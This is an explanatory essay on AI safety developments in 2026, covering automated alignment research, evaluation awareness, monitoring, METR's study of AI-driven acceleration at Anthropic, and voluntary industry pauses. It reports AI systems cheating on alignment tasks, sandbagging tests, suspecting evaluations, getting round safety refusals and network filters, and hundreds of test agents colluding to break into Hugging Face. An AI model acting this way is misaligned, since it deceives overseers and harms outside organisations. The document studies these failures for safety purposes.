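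The comparison favored the automated researchers. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the automated researchers' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which may have been lucky. Chen and colleagues accept both points and read the result as a reason to divide the work, with people designing the tests and AI searching for methods that pass them. The automated researchers also stayed close to published ideas. For flattery, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach.

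Another experiment in the paper is closer to what a gradual approach would require. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on improving the alignment of a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the Opus model scored 158. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the stronger model's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent.

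So a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one when the gap is small and the faults are already known. But the score covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and Sonnet 5 used the same kind of audit to choose its solution. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the systems were not trying hard to avoid detection.

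*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a problem that could arise even if the AI never cheats. Much alignment research has no clear measure of success and is hard for people to judge. Automated researchers could produce convincing work containing an error that neither they nor humans notice. People would then believe the next model was safe and have no reason to stop, which is worse than knowing they had failed. Chen and colleagues chose faults with established tests partly to avoid this problem, so their success does not show that anyone can solve it.

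They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Researchers can run a half-hour experiment 144 times in a row in three days. But if a fault appears only after an AI has worked on its own for three days, each experiment takes at least that long. Researchers can run many of these at once, but they have to wait for the results before using them to design the next experiment. A slower pace would directly help with faults like these.

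### Models that know they are being tested

A staged plan also needs tests that remain informative. In 2025, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, on training to reduce scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that developers did not intend. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that rare but serious failures remained, and that models often became more aware that researchers were evaluating them. A model that suspects it is being tested may hide its scheming without changing its aims. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3 but sometimes deliberately did badly on tests so that developers would not remove its abilities. Deliberate underperformance could defeat a safety threshold that depends on measuring what a model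 can do.

The findings on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show that a model's behaviour can improve while checking it becomes harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test where a safety system refused to let the model take an action, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 percent of runs and Astra in none. In another, where the model met a warning or barrier, Sol looked for a way past it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI built both tests after training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them.

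OpenAI also gave both models 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6 percent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. This suspicion could have explained Astra's better behaviour, but Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed it. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better in ordinary work, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

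Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned. At a high reasoning setting, 41.1 percent of Apollo's samples from Astra included a statement that the model might be in a test, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent.

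Testing could still be useful even if a model recognised half of all tests. Suppose a misaligned model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. If it recognises half the tests, it has a 75 percent chance of passing each one but only a 6 percent chance of passing ten in a row. If it recognises 95 percent of them, its chance of passing all ten rises to 78 percent. This calculation assumes that the test results are independent, but a model that always recognised the most important kind of test could pass every test of that kind.

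A model's awareness that it may be in a test also makes bad results harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell whether it attacked only because it had correctly worked this out. If so, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets.

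Developers can also monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. OpenAI found this less useful for Astra than for Sol, because Astra's reasoning was often shorter and revealed less about any misbehaviour. Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote, and when researchers told it to misbehave secretly, monitors sometimes missed the misbehaviour. Monitors that could see its actions as well as its reasoning did much better. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so harmful tasks that need a lot of reasoning should still be easier to catch. OpenAI's separate *Safety overview* (2026) says that developers need ways to examine a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

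The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions whether Astra is better aligned than Sol and argues that faking cannot be ruled out. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, likes the idea of making companies prove that a model is safe before they continue to the next stage, but concludes that such checkpoints are "only as good as our safety tests".

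### Beyond human level

In all these experiments, researchers could tell whether the safety method had worked, because they knew the correct answers or could read transcripts of what the model had done. If a system designed a new technology that no human understood, people could not check its work in the same way. They might have to rely on other AIs to check it, and would need some other reason to trust those AIs.

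The gaps in ability were also small. A model that can improve one scoring two points higher on a capability index may be no help with one scoring a hundred points higher. Researchers can measure how performance changes as the gap grows, but the trend could break at a level that no current model has reached. Encouraging signs in current models may not carry over to much stronger ones either. The post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* separates "mundane alignment", which makes a model safe for practical use, from the kind that would matter in an AI far more capable than people. It rates Astra much better than Sol at the first but expresses deep worry about the second.

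The models also could not have taken over the world by misbehaving, so their good conduct does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that there is no second try. Bad conduct is just as hard to extrapolate from, because how a model behaves when it plays the villain in a story about office emails may be no guide to the motives of a superintelligence.

Researchers could still collect better evidence on whether lessons from one generation of models apply to the next. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict which rare or new faults will appear in the next generation, using only what is known about the current one. Developers could record these predictions before each new model and compare them with the faults they find. A long run of accurate predictions would be a good reason to trust the next small step, though not a jump to superintelligence. Frequent surprises would be a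 reason to stop, but developers would need enough time between generations to notice them.

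## How fast AI is improving, and what warnings it has given

The time developers have between generations depends on how fast AI is improving and whether AI is speeding up its own development. In late 2026, outside researchers examined both questions inside Anthropic. They judged that progress there was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but they could not publish most of their best evidence.

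### Two years of progress in one

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

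METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that, overall, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

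Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses, and is 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR offers two explanations for why the 1.4 figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

The evidence for a lasting acceleration comes largely from models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could explain the scores by a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with the same rate of improvement before and after it. The newer internal models don't fit that explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the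 data quite well. That would still be a large acceleration, though smaller than METR's estimate.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is working at twice its old speed, it would be working at 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

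Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from quick polls on the company's chat system, and because making one person faster does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

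Even if the staff were right, the two figures could both be true. Suppose AI makes 55 percent of the company's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take 100 days then takes about 50, with 45 of them spent on the unchanged part. Making the AI infinitely fast would save only about five more days. To go much faster, Anthropic would have to use AI for more of the remaining work.

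In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam summarises an analysis by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. Faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, they find, though how much came from AI remains an open question. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out this explanation, because companies also spend money on researchers, data and smaller experiments. If Anthropic doubled its progress mainly by spending far more, the acceleration could end when the money runs out.

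The public cannot settle this disagreement, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the decision. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason for secrecy if the speed-up is dangerous, but the secrecy means outsiders have to take the 80 percent figure on trust.

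The acceleration may also be limited to some kinds of work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned it had measured "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and that progress on messier work might be slower. But METR also said its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates seemed to be still rising and AI was beginning to take over more research tasks.

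### Short tasks in real offices

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that the best-known charts of AI progress greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Many of them use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at an 80 percent success rate. But in data from inside companies, AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure above the company's own to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

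Naam calculates that horizons predicted from capability scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled programmers, while a specialist who already knows the work might be up to ten times as fast. If the specialist were ten times as fast, the gap at OpenAI would shrink to about threefold.

A gap like this matters less if horizons are growing quickly. If they doubled every four months, AI would close a 33-fold gap in about 20 months and a threefold one in about six. Naam replies that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap is widening.

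His figures are compatible with METR's. A researcher who hands an AI dozens of 16-minute tasks a day could work much faster, even if the AI could never run a project alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. The short time horizons suggest that full automation is some way off more strongly than they suggest that AI has had little effect so far.

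Statisticians have also questioned what the horizons measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of real work, the horizons at OpenAI and Google could soon rise quickly, then slow once they pass half an hour.

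The trend seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Whether the acceleration will become an explosion

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, gives the most alarming reading of it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one increase in speed does not show that the speed will keep increasing. On an index where exponential progress appears as a straight line, doubling the slope means that capability doubles in half the time. If the slope then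 stays constant, growth is faster but still exponential.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what would have to be true for growth to run away completely. A common model is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*,

where *A* is AI's capability, *k* sets the overall speed and *r* is how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and capability is finite at every date. If *r* is even slightly above 1, capability becomes infinite at a definite time.

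For example, suppose capability starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year. When *r* is 1, capability reaches about 2.7 after a year. When *r* is 2, capability after *t* years is 1/(1 − *t*), so it reaches 2 after six months and 10 after about 11 months, and becomes infinite after a year. Ord calls this singular growth. He expects some limit to stop the process before anything real becomes infinite, but capability could rise enormously before it reached that limit.

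We cannot tell which kind of growth we are in by measuring today's growth, because that covers only a small part of the curve. If capability *A* grows at a rate *f*(*A*), the time it takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from today's level upwards. That integral depends on the growth rate at every level AI has yet to reach.

Suppose growth is exponential, with *f*(*A*) = *A*, until capability reaches 10, and after that *f*(*A*) = *A*²/10. Observers would see steady exponential growth for the first 2.3 years, but one year later capability would be infinite. Conversely, if *f*(*A*) = *A*² up to 10 and 10*A* from then on, early growth would look like an explosion but then settle into a fast exponential. Neither METR's evidence of acceleration nor Naam's evidence of slower growth can therefore prove or rule out an intelligence explosion.

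### The time between generations

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to build and train each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), by which point there have been infinitely many doublings. The table compares this with two other cases, counting only completed doublings.

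| Time since the start | Every doubling takes two years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last | The same, but never less than three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 2 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 years | 2 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 years | 2 times | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | 4 times | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | – | 512 times |

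Ord proves that growth in such step-by-step models is singular only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Adding the same small amount in each generation is enough if the generation times shrink fast enough. If they don't, growth can't be singular however large the improvements are, because only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero, so he expects any explosion to be faster than exponential but not singular.

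For safety, the difference between the last two columns hardly matters. Growth of 512 times in five years is finite but would still be extremely hard to manage. The model does, however, add a reason for the compulsory wait between generations that Amodei proposes. If developers could not evade the wait, it would set a minimum generation time and so rule out singular growth.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October, only one to three months apart. These may not all be separate generations, since developers can train one underlying model in several ways, and the dates are too vague to show whether the intervals are shrinking. If they are, developers will have less and less time to check each model, as Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, warns in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

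### Physical limits

Physical work may keep generation times from getting very short. Engineers have to build chip factories, training runs take weeks or months, and many scientific questions can't be answered without experiments. However fast AI does everything else, this work limits overall progress, just as the part of Anthropic's work that AI does not speed up limits Anthropic's overall pace.

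METR found no sign of a bottleneck in computing power, data or methods that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop in AI research into three steps. More capable AI does more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 percent gain in capability adds 3 percent to research work, each percent of work adds 0.5 percent to total effort, and each percent of effort adds 0.6 percent to capability. The first gain then leads to a second of 0.9 percent (3 × 0.5 × 0.6), and the gains keep shrinking. If the last number were 0.7, the second gain would be 1.05 percent, and the gains would keep growing.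 The product of the three numbers corresponds to Yudkowsky's *k*, and a small change in any of them can move it above or below 1.

Davidson thinks the METR study shows that the first step is much stronger than he had believed. On the second step, he takes the doubling of Anthropic's speed as evidence against the strictest bottleneck theories, because a shortage of computing power for experiments did not prevent it. But the shortage could still come later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

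Physical limits also slow some dangers more than others. An AI that designs a new drug still needs people to make it and patients to try it, while one that breaks into computers needs no laboratory. The most serious incidents of 2026 were computer break-ins.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. From 11 to 13 July, agents in the test attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

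METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning on 26 August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

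The attack is good evidence for the worry behind instrumental convergence, because hundreds of agents with the ordinary aim of doing well on a test decided that breaking into another company would help, and worked together to do it. It is weak evidence that AIs want power for its own sake, since the agents were still pursuing that aim. It also showed that AIs can cooperate far more during a single test than its designers intended.

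Other incidents followed or came to light. dprkay links to an OpenAI report on a breach of the company's own infrastructure on 19 July, also during security evaluations. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest of them in April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

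### A threshold that may already have passed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also sets a warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation could plausibly be the cause. Rodriguez reports that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

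In May, METR criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. In its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

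KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra believes it already had.

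People who follow the field closely had not expected this either. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

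### Whether there was time to learn

Supporters of gradual progress hoped for warnings like these. The systems caused real but limited harm, people could still switch them off, and investigators could read what the agents had written to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their plans afterwards, and OpenAI paused some of its training.

But the warnings took a long time to surface. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to trace it to its own agents, and the public waited 46 days for METR's investigation. Anthropic disclosed its first breach at least three months after it happened. METR published its review of the acceleration threshold 16 weeks after 15 July, and Anthropic finished training at least two more models in that time.

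Learning about a fault was also not enough to fix it. Two months after OpenAI traced the July attack, the company still could not reliably stop an agent in training from reaching the outside internet.

Each of these delays would have been more dangerous if AI had been improving faster. If OpenAI was improving its models at the rate METR measured at Anthropic, it made about three months of progress at the old rate in the 46 days before METR's investigation came out. At ten times the old rate, it would have made about 15 months of progress in that time, and developers might have built several stronger generations of models before anyone outside understood what had gone wrong with the first.

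Slower progress would have given people more time to use these warnings, but it would not have made them notice the attack sooner. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Better monitoring could have helped OpenAI find out sooner, however fast AI was improving.

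## Attempts to slow down, and who supports them

After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work, while most of their competitors carried on. People who want an AI slowdown often cite the time biologists persuaded a whole field to stop together.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues responded with a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Other genetic research continued.

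The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. One of their ideas was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They ruled out a few experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By Berg's own account, scientists around the world observed the moratorium. The Soviet Union, however, was secretly setting up a biological weapons programme that came to use genetic engineering.

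Asilomar is a good precedent for staged development, since the biologists stopped, agreed on safeguards for each level of risk and then resumed. But most of them were academics who depended on public grants, so the agencies that funded them could enforce the rules, and hardly anyone stood to lose much money by waiting seven months. Biologists could also test directly whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, whereas an AI system might behave better if it suspects it is being tested. The feared accidents didn't happen even after the research resumed, so nobody can tell whether the moratorium prevented any.

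### The 2023 letter and the end of a pledge

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The letter called on every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused.

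No leading company agreed to the pause. Elon Musk signed the letter, then announced his own new AI company that July. Even so, nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter, and Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. The public therefore saw something like a six-month gap between generations, but developers did not use it to agree on audited safety rules.

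Amodei declined to sign, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for alignment research, but a weaker one to what the signatories asked for, because developers and governments could have set up audits without dangerous models to study.

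Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, included a pledge to stop development if safeguards fell behind. The company dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge like the original is most useful when competitors are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. But pausing then also hurts the company most and is least likely to slow the industry as a whole.

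### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack and could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had critical hacking abilities. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests, according to Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026).

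Astra's release began on 3 September, six days after the big run restarted. Two competitors released models before it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, while OpenAI's big run was still on hold, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 9to5Mac reported. Anthropic had also made a smaller stop, halting outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

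By 25 September, OpenAI had announced its next pause, a broader one that would stop all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributes this decision to the agent that got past a network filter on 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), links it instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no date for resuming, but required that it first be confident it had additional safeguards.

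A few days later, news broke that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. Of all the slowdowns of 2026, this one comes closest to controlled development as its supporters describe it, because OpenAI tested a model, found a fault and decided not to release it to the public. However, the model had already been built.

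### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Amodei links to it where he introduces the phrase in his 12 September essay. He says he changed his mind about slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

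Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use the time to improve alignment. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into what can go wrong. According to the Indian Express, the other work he has in mind includes research into what happens inside models, longer testing and more careful day-to-day operations. In the terms of Bostrom's model, he thinks a year of delay would have reduced the risk very little in 2023 but would reduce it a lot now. This is the judgement of an expert close to the research, but he doesn't estimate how far the risk would fall.

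Getting an extra year would take much more than occasional short delays. If AI is one year from a critical level at the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, returning to the old pace would make that two years. The whole industry would therefore have to give up all of its recent acceleration to gain the year Amodei wants.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this step lets outsiders check Anthropic's work but does not slow it down.

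Altman agreed that companies need to pace frontier AI development and promised to let evaluators in too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan.

### Evaluators inside the company

By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing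 part of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, in Global Security Mag, quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. He expects them to miss a great deal, since they would have to read as many reports as employees do while designing their own tests. Amodei's model for the arrangement is the supervision of large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators.

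Inside access has already proved useful. METR learned that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, which outsiders relying on the report could not have known. But METR had no power to make Anthropic slow down. Evaluators are more useful for making an agreement to slow down possible, because they would let each company trust that the others were keeping to it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

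On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage, in which Amodei calls a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

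Anthropic is using the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Mynavi News reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access. Staff are also reviewing the data and training environments for faults that could cause a model to learn bad behavior. UA.News reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

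Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei accepts that they will make up some of the lost time. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted the internal use of another. However, Anthropic had announced two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

Some readers wondered whether the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend these weeks on later stages of training anyway. That is possible, since the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Another commenter replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead during the delay. A third pointed out that the company is also moving many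 researchers from capabilities to safety work. That is a sacrifice, which makes a purely cosmetic delay less likely. METR's staff could help settle the question by checking when Anthropic had originally planned to start.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the delay was announced, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's price movement, less than two weeks after the company joined the stock market, is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost. Almost nine delays of this length would add up to a year.

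### Whether any pause has made a model safer

There is no good public evidence that any of these pauses made a model safer. Showing that one did would require a comparison, such as testing the same model before and after the work done during the pause, with tests not used in that work.

Astra behaved better than its predecessor on several tests, but the two models differ in many ways besides the August pause, and OpenAI has not isolated the pause's effect. Rodriguez complains that the testers could not tell whether Astra was safe and that OpenAI released it anyway. The pause did not solve containment either, since an agent in training got past OpenAI's network filter 23 days after the big training run restarted.

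Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept a faulty model away from the public. That reduces the harm the model can do, even if nobody repairs it, but OpenAI's staff could still encounter the fault inside the company.

Security work is easier to verify than alignment. Once Anthropic closes a hole in its software, thieves can no longer use it, whether or not the model is aligned. But the figure of 18,000 does not measure how serious those weaknesses were or how many remain. The effect on alignment will be unknown at least until the next model exists. Anthropic could make its January decision easier to judge by publishing beforehand which results would justify going ahead.

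### Why companies do not stop alone

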